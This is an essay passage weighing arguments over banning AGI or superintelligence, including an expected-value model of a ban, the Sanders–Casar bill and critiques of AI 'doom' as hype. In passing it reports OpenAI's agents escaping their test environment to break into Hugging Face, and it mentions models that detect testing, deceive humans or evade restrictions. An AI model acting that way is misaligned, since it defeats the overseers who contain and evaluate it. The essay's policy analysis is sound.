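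Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, systems that people can control and that help experts rather than replace them. Tools can also eliminate jobs. If a tool lets one translator do the work of ten, the other nine will have work only if people want ten times as much translation. Aguirre acknowledges that such tools would be highly disruptive, but thinks people could govern the disruption as they do with other powerful technologies.

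### Aguirre's case for closing the gates

Aguirre believes AGI is possible, and in 2025 he thought it was only a few years away. He defines it as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence (the A, G and I) at or above the level of the most capable people. A system with one or two of these properties can be a useful tool, but one with all three could replace people completely, and Aguirre thinks it would be "inherently uncontrollable" because nobody could understand or predict it.

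He overstates how far experts agree with him about timing. He writes that the vast majority of experts no longer find it tenable that AGI is decades away, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median date given by experts who assumed that AGI would arrive was 2050. Different definitions of AGI may explain part of the gap. His case doesn't depend on agreement about a date, though, as long as the danger is real and a government would need time to act.

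Many of his other premises also appear in the work of critics who doubt AGI or take no position on it:

| Premise | Gebru and Torres | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Aguirre | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | No |
| AGI is near | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | No |
| "AGI" has a usable definition | No | No, people dispute it | Yes | No |
| AGI could escape human control | Treated as a distraction | Not needed | Yes | No |
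| Nobody can now show that AGI would be safe | Yes | In part: generality makes testing harder | Yes | Mostly |
| A few companies should not choose the goal for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI should help people, not replace them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers should build more specific or limited systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre and Gebru agree only loosely on what to build instead. Aguirre would allow a very general chatbot if people supervised it closely and it was no more capable than they were. Gebru would object that nobody had said what the chatbot was for. Aguirre's definition of AGI would also exclude a highly autonomous system with one narrow purpose, such as a weapon that chose its own targets. Gebru could consider the weapon well scoped and still want to forbid it because of what it did.

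Without the claims that AGI is possible and near, Aguirre's case still supports choosing a different goal, but it gives much less support to the laws he proposes. He wants governments to put hard limits on the computing power that companies can use to train and run AI. Such limits would also stop some harmless and useful systems, but he thinks this is justified because he expects AGI to be built otherwise.

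Aguirre's opposition to AGI is conditional, even though his language about the end of the human era sounds absolute. He allows that people may one day choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once they understand the science and have institutions that can manage the consequences. Gebru and Torres would oppose AGI as long as the term meant a system without a defined task, however much the science improved.

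### Dropping a goal, defunding it and banning it

"Reject AGI" could mean that researchers should stop aiming at it, that people should stop funding it, or that governments should prohibit it. The six traps support the first demand. A laboratory can stop aiming at AGI without anyone's permission, and thinking another goal is better is a good enough reason. If the laboratory later decides it was wrong, it can change its mind.

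Dropping the goal might not prevent AGI, though. A company that wanted only to please its customers might make its chatbot a little more capable every year until it met someone's definition of AGI. A company could also obey a ban without dropping the goal, by staying below a limit on computing power while looking for a more efficient way to reach AGI.

To stop funding AGI, a government has to believe the money would do more good elsewhere. It could end research grants for AGI and refuse to subsidize data centres that companies justify by promising AGI. But private firms would carry on, because they don't need the grants.

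Banning AGI needs a stronger justification than rejecting it as a goal, because a ban overrides the choices of people who disagree. Its supporters have to show that building AGI would endanger or wrong other people, and that the ban would do more good than harm. A researcher could agree with everything Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write about the six traps and still oppose a ban.

In 2023, a member of the Truthdig audience asked Gebru what policies to support instead of a pause. She called for companies to disclose their training data and to use people's work only if those people had opted in. She also wanted protection for exploited workers and action on harmful uses of AI, such as mistaken arrests based on face recognition. She thinks existing agencies can regulate AI companies much as they regulate other companies.

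Her untestability argument could still lead to something close to a ban. In most countries a company can't sell a new medicine until trials have shown that it is safe enough for a particular use. A government could apply the same rule to AI. If Gebru and Torres are right that no test could show AGI to be safe, the rule would keep AGI off the market without having to name it. But DeepMind could still sell its system if it made a good safety case.

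A rule about sales would not cover what companies do before they sell a system, such as the testing during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Aguirre would therefore require safety guarantees before companies develop the most dangerous systems as well as before they release them. That would cover the earlier stage, but regulators would have to judge the safety of a system that nobody had built yet.

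## Whether a ban is cheap insurance for someone who thinks AGI impossible

A person who is almost sure that nobody can build AGI might still support a ban as insurance. The argument is that a ban may prevent a catastrophe if AGI turns out to be possible, and does no harm if AGI is impossible, because it then forbids nothing that anyone could do.

The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as if God exists because they give up little if they are wrong and gain eternal happiness if they are right.

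Some supporters of a ban come close to this argument. Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which organized a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. In *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tegmark debates the statement with Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, signed the statement even though he thinks nobody yet knows how to turn it into a well-drafted law. He also says he can't imagine an argument that would bring his estimate of the chance of doom below 1%. Tegmark thinks protection would require little sacrifice, because safety standards would noticeably slow only the race to superintelligence, while companies went on developing medical treatments and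 self-driving cars.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the social and economic impact of AI, opposes a ban in his Persuasion essay *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. Its subtitle, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," implies only that a ban would be pointless, but his main complaint is that a ban would do harm by stopping a lot of useful work.

### The argument in symbols

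A ban is worth having if

*p*·*d*·*r*·*L* + *H* > *C* + *p*·*B*

The symbols mean the following:

- *p* is the credence that people can build AGI.
- *d* is the chance of disaster if they can and there is no ban.
- *r* is the share of that risk that the ban removes, so a ban that always worked would have an *r* of 1.
- *L* is the loss if the disaster happens.
- *H* is the harms of the attempt that the ban would prevent, such as wasted money and the mistreatment of data workers.
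- *C* is what the ban costs whether or not AGI is possible, including inspectors' salaries and useful products that companies would have to abandon.
- *B* is the benefits of AGI that people would give up if AGI is possible.

The left side is what people gain from the ban, and the right side is what they lose. *L* and *B* matter only if AGI is possible, so *p* multiplies them but not *H* or *C*.

The simple insurance argument assumes that *C* is zero. If *H* is also zero, *p* cancels out and the condition becomes *d*·*r*·*L* > *B* for any *p* above zero. Someone who gives AGI one chance in a million and someone who expects it next year should then reach the same verdict on the ban. This is why the argument appeals to people who want to persuade doubters. But it works only if *C* really is zero. Once *C* is larger than *H*, the verdict depends on *p* again.

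### Three cases

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the loss *L* is $1,000 trillion, or about ten years of the world's economic output. The chance of disaster *d* is 10% and the ban removes half the risk, so *r* is 0.5. The benefits forgone, *B*, are $20 trillion. The ban costs $1 trillion in any case and prevents $0.2 trillion of harm from the attempt. The results, in trillions of dollars, are:

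| Credence *p* | Risk removed (*p*·*d*·*r*·*L*) | Harms avoided (*H*) | Cost in any case (*C*) | Benefits forgone (*p*·*B*) | Net value of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.77 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | +0.7 |

Someone whose credence in AGI is zero should pay nothing to insure against it, so the only remaining question is whether *H* is greater than *C*. A ban could pass that test if *C* were low enough, but it would then be a policy for protecting data workers and electricity customers, and its supporters would have to compare it with more direct ones. If fair pay and proper charges for electricity would remove most of the harm anyway, a supporter can credit the ban only with removing the rest.

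At a credence of 0.001, the possibility of AGI makes almost no difference to the result, but at 0.05 it makes the ban worth having. With these numbers, the ban becomes worthwhile above a credence of (*C* − *H*)/(*d*·*r*·*L* − *B*) = 0.8/30, or about 0.027. Someone who is 90% sure that a proof rules out AGI might still give AGI a credence of 0.05. So a person most people would call a disbeliever could still have a reason to support the ban.

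Someone like Pinker, who mainly doubts the catastrophe, might set *d* at 0.1% instead of 10%. If AGI is possible, the ban would then remove only $0.5 trillion of risk while sacrificing $20 trillion of benefits. A higher credence that AGI is possible would therefore make the ban look worse to that person.

People who think "AGI" has no definite meaning can't give *p* a value. They could use the formula if they replaced AGI with something they can describe, such as a system that could shut down a country's power grid and resist attempts to switch it off. Other doubters should probably do the same, because a system could fall well short of AGI and still cause a disaster. A low credence in AGI therefore doesn't imply a low credence in everything a ban might prevent.

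### Pascal's mugging

Halt advocates would object that human extinction is far worse than losing ten years of economic output. If *L* is 100 times larger, a credence of 0.001 is enough to justify the ban, because it removes $5 trillion of risk and costs about $1 trillion. If *L* includes everyone who might live in the next million years, a credence of one in a billion may be enough. For any *p* above zero, a large enough *L* makes the ban worthwhile, provided that *B* doesn't grow as well.

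Eliezer Yudkowsky, who advocates a halt, named this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if the victim refuses. The threat is almost certainly false, but if the number is large enough, the expected number of deaths is still enormous, so the victim seems obliged to pay. Most people would conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning. Yudkowsky does not regard his own warnings as a mugging, because he thinks a disaster is likely.

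One response is to ignore every probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But any limit is arbitrary, and someone who ignores a thousand such risks may be ignoring a substantial combined risk. Another response is to assume a maximum for how bad any outcome can be, though any particular maximum is hard to justify.

Kaplan's essay suggests a more useful reply. He proposes replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the argument for doom and noticing "how much more plausible it seems". Advanced AI might help people deflect an asteroid or design a vaccine against every dangerous virus. If so, *B* includes human survival too. With the larger *L*, a ban removes a 5% chance of losing everything if AGI is possible, since *d*·*r* is 0.05. If the ban also gave up a 5% chance that AGI would prevent an equally large loss, the two would cancel, and the doubter would again have to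 compare *H* with *C*.

Tegmark would answer that most benefits of superintelligence can wait. In the debate he says that people would be much better off getting it safely in 20 years than racing to build it in three. This is a good answer for asteroids, because one large enough to end civilization is extremely unlikely to arrive in the next 20 years. It is a weaker answer for people with fatal diseases, who might die before the ban ended. The argument also works only for a temporary ban, because a permanent one would give up the benefits for good.

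Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and carried out the test. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, contrasts this with AI, for which nobody has produced a comparable calculation. The arguments against AGI by van Rooij and by Landgrebe and Smith may give the people they persuade the same reassurance, but they depend on disputed assumptions about people and machines, whereas the physicists were calculating how well-studied particles behave.

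The comparison with a mugging also fails for someone whose credence is 5%, though it holds for someone whose credence is one in a billion. People sensibly insure their houses against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year.

These people are hard to tell apart because most people can't distinguish very small probabilities by feel. In the debate, Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. He later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. With the numbers in the table, the ban is worth $50 billion in reduced risk at 0.01% and $500 billion at 0.1%, and few people could say which probability better expressed their opinion. Tegmark estimated a more than 90% chance that people would lose control of superintelligence if governments did nothing. The host of the debate,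 Liron Shapira, thought this gap explained nearly all their disagreement about policy, and that both would want similar rules if they agreed on 25%. But some of Ball's objections are about the downsides of a ban, and he could hold those objections at any probability.

### What an effective ban has to restrict

If AGI is impossible, a law against the finished machine costs almost nothing, because nobody can break it. But the same law would give little protection if AGI were possible, because officials could not prosecute anyone until the machine existed, and halt advocates think that would be too late. To prevent AGI, a government has to act earlier, by limiting the chips that companies buy, the models they train or the research they publish. Companies already do these things, so limiting them has costs even if AGI is impossible. *r* and *C* therefore tend to rise together, and an argument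 for a ban has to take both values from the same kind of ban.

Kaplan argues that no clear test separates present AI from superintelligence, or research that leads to it from research that doesn't. The only effective ban, he writes, would "stop all related research" and take the leading models off the market. He also doubts that governments could enforce a ban by looking for data centres in satellite images, since a data centre might be used to stream films or process Amazon orders. He exaggerates this second difficulty, because inspectors could visit the building or examine its records, and a limit on the computing power used in training would apply whatever the company intended. But such a limit would forbid some training even if AGI is impossible.

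Halt advocates largely agree that an effective ban would be severe. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a single paper in 2017 made today's language models practical. It argues that further discoveries might let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, and that no government could then stop them all. It therefore proposes making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms, which it estimates would deter 99.9% of people and leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. It calls the need for such measures "very bad news". Yudkowsky and Soares think the ban is justified because they put *p* and *d* very high. A person who thinks AGI is impossible would be supporting the same policing of researchers who, in that person's view, could never succeed.

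Tegmark is more optimistic about separating superintelligence from everything else. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he points out that governments banned human cloning even though it could have been very profitable. Medicine lost very little from that ban, because doctors can treat nearly every disease without trying to produce a cloned baby.

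AI probably doesn't divide as neatly. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a separate tool, and a government could leave it alone. But the models that proved famous mathematical conjectures in 2026 also write software and hack into computers. Ball foresaw this difficulty in the debate. He said he expected that by about 2030 there would be a system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up AI research and surpassed everyone at coding and legal reasoning. He did not think it would be inherently dangerous, but he thought almost any legal definition of superintelligence would include it.

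Ball also thinks a ban would leave somebody in charge of the banned technology. To find out whether superintelligence could be safe, researchers would have to build at least large parts of it, and a government would have to decide who was allowed to. The result might be a monopoly or an international cartel. A critic who opposes AGI mainly because it gives a few companies too much power should count this risk as part of *C*.

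If only one country adopted a ban, it might also fall behind its rivals. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible needn't worry about losing a race to build it, but might still worry about falling behind in ordinary AI, which armies and businesses use.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI.

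*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. But most researchers would call a system that merely matches people AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced his plan, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the summary's definition would have covered a product that was already on sale.

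*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's two-part definition of superintelligence. A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second part doesn't depend on a general notion of intelligence, so it avoids some of the difficulty of defining AGI. The first part doesn't specify whether a system has to beat an average person or the best expert in each field.

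The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That limit is not very high by current standards, since Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of its 2024 model, Llama 3.1. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules, so its length would depend on how quickly politicians set up the department. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department.

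After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means a government dissolves them. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

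The bill's broadest rule may be its ban on systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as Del Schlangen quoted it in the libertarian magazine Reason in November. It lists six, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

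Schlangen argues that the ban would outlaw AI that people already use. The best evidence comes from Sanders and Casar, who say in their own press release that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the ban's list. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so an engineer who suspected that a model had a listed ability and carried on anyway could face them.

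Reason opposes most regulation, but on this point the charge seems right. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden capability. That could work for a narrow skill, but it would be much harder to remove the ability to speed up AI research from a model that is good at mathematics and programming, because AI research consists largely of those two things.

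If the doubters are right and superintelligence is impossible, no characteristic could lead to it, so the rule's general definition would cover nothing. The rule would still outlaw the six listed abilities, which models could have anyway. A doubter may have good reasons to forbid some of them, such as preventing a model from helping terrorists design a virus. But those reasons belong under *H*, or under the ordinary regulation of weapons and hacking, and they do not support a ban on automating research.

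If Schlangen is right, many people could therefore lose models they rely on. The law might also reduce the harms of trying to build AGI more than a narrow ban would, because companies would need fewer data centres if they had to withdraw their best models. Someone who thinks chatbots do more harm than good might support the law even if they were certain that AGI is impossible, but someone who finds chatbots useful would need to think that AGI is fairly likely to be achievable and that it would be dangerous.

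Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Such a law would let most users keep their current chatbots, so its *C* should be lower, but it would still restrict a real activity. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but Schlangen found that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

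### The resilience objection

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, raise a different objection to restrictions in their 2025 essay. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few approved organizations can make society more fragile. Knowledge spreads and computing gets cheaper, so other people will probably obtain similar systems eventually. By then, the people who defend hospitals and banks will have had less chance to use the technology and learn its weaknesses. If everyone relies on the same few approved models, a single flaw may also affect everyone at once.

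Kaplan gives an example from computer security. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found more than 10,000 severe software flaws within hours. Kaplan suspects there were far fewer distinct flaws, but thinks the same system could probably have repaired them almost as quickly as it found them. The Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit a hospital's security team from possessing a model that could break into computers, even to test the hospital's own defences, and foreign criminals would be less likely than the hospital to obey.

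If the objection is right, *C* is higher in the formula, because weaker defences are costly even if AGI never arrives. Suppose they add $0.5 trillion to the ban's cost in the earlier example. At a credence of 5%, the ban would still be worth having, but only just, with gains of $2.7 trillion and a cost of $2.5 trillion. If they added $1 trillion, the cost would be $3 trillion and the ban would no longer be worth having. *r* may also be lower, if a country with little experience of advanced AI would cope worse when somebody broke the ban.

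Halt advocates reply that resilience helps only if people survive the first disaster. Tegmark accepts that societies usually learn from their mistakes. People invented cars before seat belts and speed limits, and they used fire long before they had fire engines. But he thinks superintelligence is like hydrogen bombs, which governments don't let people buy because one mistake could be too many. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book adds that it is better to act early because better algorithms will make a later ban harsher and more likely to fail.

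This reply is convincing if *p* and *d* are substantial, because practice at repairing software would not help people whom a superintelligence had already killed. But the reply fails for someone who thinks AGI is impossible, because that person expects attacks to come from people using ordinary AI, which is the danger that resilience addresses.

Even someone who believes in AGI can support both resilience and some restrictions. A government could let security teams use existing models while preventing companies from training much more powerful ones. Defenders have less need for a stronger model if attackers can't get one either. The plan depends on stopping other countries and criminals from training their own, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could do that for long.

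### Rules that cost little if AGI is impossible

The insurance argument would work better with a rule that hardly affected anyone unless a system became dangerous. A limit on computing power applies to every large training run, whether or not AGI is possible. Tegmark's proposal in the debate comes closer to such a rule. He would be happy to begin by requiring only that, before releasing a system, a company make a good quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government. If AGI is impossible, no system will come close to overthrowing the government, so companies should find the requirement easy to meet.

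Ball makes a similar point by imagining a law that requires the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support it, but it wouldn't worry him much, because he expects all nine justices would vote no.

Under this requirement, *C* depends on how much proof a regulator demands. Ball says that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for facts about a plane's parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Tegmark replies that a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to show by calculation that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers know how to make that calculation for a reactor, but nobody yet knows how to make it for a general AI model, especially one that can tell when people are testing it. A strict regulator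 might therefore reject a harmless chatbot because its makers couldn't produce the number. *C* would then be high again, even if AGI were impossible.

A requirement that applied only before release would also do nothing about accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Demanding the same proof before training would slow down a larger number of harmless projects.

Ball's greater fear is that the rule would broaden. Once a regulator had the power to block a model, he expects that unions and established businesses would want it to consider job losses too. The regulator might then reject a model that would benefit most people. Ball treats this as one of the main drawbacks of regulation. Many AI-ethics critics would disagree, because they want workers to have a say over AI. They would count at least some of the protected jobs under *H*, so even with zero credence that AGI is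 achievable, they could support a law whose drawbacks Ball considered too great.

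## Whether demanding a ban strengthens the hype

Many people who think AGI is a fantasy refuse to call for a ban because they fear that doing so would make AGI seem more believable. A senator who proposes to outlaw superintelligence suggests to voters and investors that somebody may soon build it. That could help AI companies raise money, whether or not the ban ever passes.

### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Belshaw, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*). Vinsel describes critics who accept a company's prediction of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers. For example, a critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds may help Meta, because investors would pay a lot for a company that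 could do that.

Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con*, make the same complaint about talk of human extinction. They begin with a meeting in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call p(doom) a "ruse" that leaves people in awe of the technology and too distracted to notice what it is doing to others. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters after face-recognition software confused him with a thief. They criticize both "boosters", who promise that machine intelligence will improve the world, and "doomers", who fear that it will destroy it. According to a review of the book, netwars' *The AI Con* (2025), they see the two camps as closely related, despite their opposite predictions.

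Halt advocates are doomers in this sense, but they are not guilty of criti-hype if their claims are right. A doctor who warns that a new painkiller is dangerously strong isn't hyping it if the warning is true. Anyone who accuses halt advocates of hype therefore needs a separate reason to think they have exaggerated. A doubter who has such a reason can still use Vinsel's idea to decide what to say in public.

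AI-ethics critics can make the same mistake of accepting the advertising, for example by warning that chatbots will soon do everything a nurse does. Bender and Hanna avoid this by arguing that companies replace good services with poor imitations.

Critics in 2026 claimed that talk of doom raises AI companies' valuations, draws attention away from present harms, leads to rules that suit the leading firms, and shifts blame from companies to machines. A demand for a ban might have only some of these effects.

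### Higher valuations

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British socialist writer Richard Seymour makes the financial argument that people who say their work could end humanity are also saying that it is extremely important and deserves enormous investment. In a November interview, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru connected the warnings to the companies' plans to sell shares and win defence contracts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that hype about AGI can last longer than most hype because nobody knows when AGI is due. Investors can keep waiting, and both the promises and the threats keep them interested.

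The evidence that warnings raise valuations is thin. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion while public concern about extinction was also rising. But they suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both impressed investors and worried the public. One of the seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the explanation is reasonable regardless. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) treats the amount of talk about AI as one possible sign of a financial bubble, but also finds that several of the main companies have real revenues, which presumably attract some of the investment.

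Events in September are hard to reconcile with the theory that AI companies' warnings are simply a sales pitch. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) report in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in The American Prospect, that Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety". If warnings made OpenAI's shares more valuable, this would have been a good time to sell them. Wimbish and Dayen suspect that the real reason for slowing down may be how fast the companies are spending money. Gebru told Duran that the companies had stepped up the warnings before their share sales and were now using the warnings as an excuse not to hold any. Either explanation could be true of a particular company. But if a sale and a cancelled sale both confirm the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it.

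A demand for a ban also differs from a warning, because investors lose money if the ban passes. Suppose they think a company will be worth $3 trillion if it builds AGI and $500 billion if it doesn't, and they give AGI a 10% chance. They should value the company at $750 billion. If a campaign for a ban persuades them the chance is 12%, the value rises to $800 billion. But if they also now see a 10% chance of a ban that would leave the company worth $300 billion, the value falls back to $750 billion (0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 300).

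On these assumptions, the campaign helps the company only if investors take AGI more seriously than they take the ban. That is a real problem for a bill with little chance of passing, like the one from Sanders and Casar, but the objection weakens as a ban becomes more likely.

### Attention to present harms

The technology journalist Paris Marx argued in an October interview that governments should regulate what AI is doing now and stop worrying about superintelligence (Goodman 2026, *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*). Branko Marcetic makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), which also blames exaggerated claims about AI for its use in war and health care before it is ready. It is plausible that advertising has this effect, but less plausible that halt advocates do, since a hospital manager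 who believed that AI might escape human control would have a reason to buy less of it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether fear of extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it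 would matter.

As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second of these increases was too small to rule out chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

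One result does support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all were false, three or four would be expected to pass an uncorrected test by chance. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

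These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people indifferent to bias or job losses. The early study that Häggström cites, in which reading about AI safety increased support for tackling ethics problems, supports this. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read the headlines, not after months of similar news. They also can't show whether an editor who prints a story about extinction leaves out one about face recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in September, similarly concludes that the findings are evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

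The evidence about governments is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In August 2026, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, prosecutors from 47 US states announced that Meta would pay at least $12 billion over products they said were addictive and harmful to children, as Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) reports. Interest in rogue AI evidently didn't stop the prosecutors, though they must have started work on the case much earlier.

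Britain is a better example for the critics. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), the journalist Leigh Phillips writes that the UK's AI Security Institute has moved from evaluating ethical concerns to studying cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Phillips cites this as a sign that serious people outside the industry are worried. A critic could equally say that a public body has stopped doing the work the critics consider urgent. Whether the change was a mistake depends on how great the catastrophic risks are, which the two sides dispute.

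### Rules that suit the leading firms

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Gebru called such efforts regulatory capture in an interview two days later, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). She said the executives were describing faulty products as "superintelligent" and lobbying for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws. Wimbish and Dayen see signs of "cartelization" in reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards organization, and in Amodei's suggestion that governments let the biggest firms coordinate.

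This claim has better evidence than the one about valuations, because the companies asked to coordinate and signed standards that nobody can enforce. It is less clear that they needed fear of extinction to get such standards. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing down the danger. AI executives might have obtained the same voluntary standards by promising jobs.

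Capture could also produce binding rules that only large companies can afford to follow, such as a licence to train advanced models that took a hundred lawyers and two years to obtain. The Sanders–Casar bill might have the same effect, because companies would need a government charter once the pause ended. But a flat limit on computing power, with no exceptions, would first affect the firms closest to the limit, and smaller rivals could catch up. Anyone who fears capture therefore has more reason to object to licences and self-regulation than to an outright ban.

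### Blaming the machine

In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026), the computer scientist Talia Ringer argues that talk of powerful machines lets companies "launder responsibility to the tools they build". Twenty-seven winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, had signed a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They were objecting to how AI companies behave, although the title sounds like a complaint about AI systems. In Ringer's view, the companies treat famous open problems as tests of their products and rush out the results in a way that harms mathematics. Saying only that AI is changing the field would leave out the people who made those decisions.

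Ringer thinks accounts of the Hugging Face break-in can do the same. "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face" is true, but people at OpenAI designed the environment the agents escaped from and gave them tests that were too hard. An engineer trying to prevent another break-in needs to know what the agents did, and a court deciding who should pay needs to know what the company did.

The claim that such language protects companies in court has little support so far. Common-law courts have generally held keepers of wild animals strictly liable because the animals are dangerous and hard to control, so the keeper of an escaped tiger can't avoid paying for a bite by arguing that the tiger acted on its own. A company that calls its AI dangerous and hard to control may likewise be helping the people who sue it. Public Citizen's lawyers quote the executives' warnings at length, and California alleges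 that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. The courts haven't decided either case, so describing AI as independent may still help OpenAI's defense.

Language could still affect what the public thinks. A voter who hears that "AI" will take jobs might not ask which employer plans to cut them. According to the review of anthropomorphism, describing AI in human terms can obscure the human decisions behind it. That seems right, but it is a reason to mention the companies when demanding a ban rather than to drop the demand.

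### Whether the people giving the warnings mean them

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

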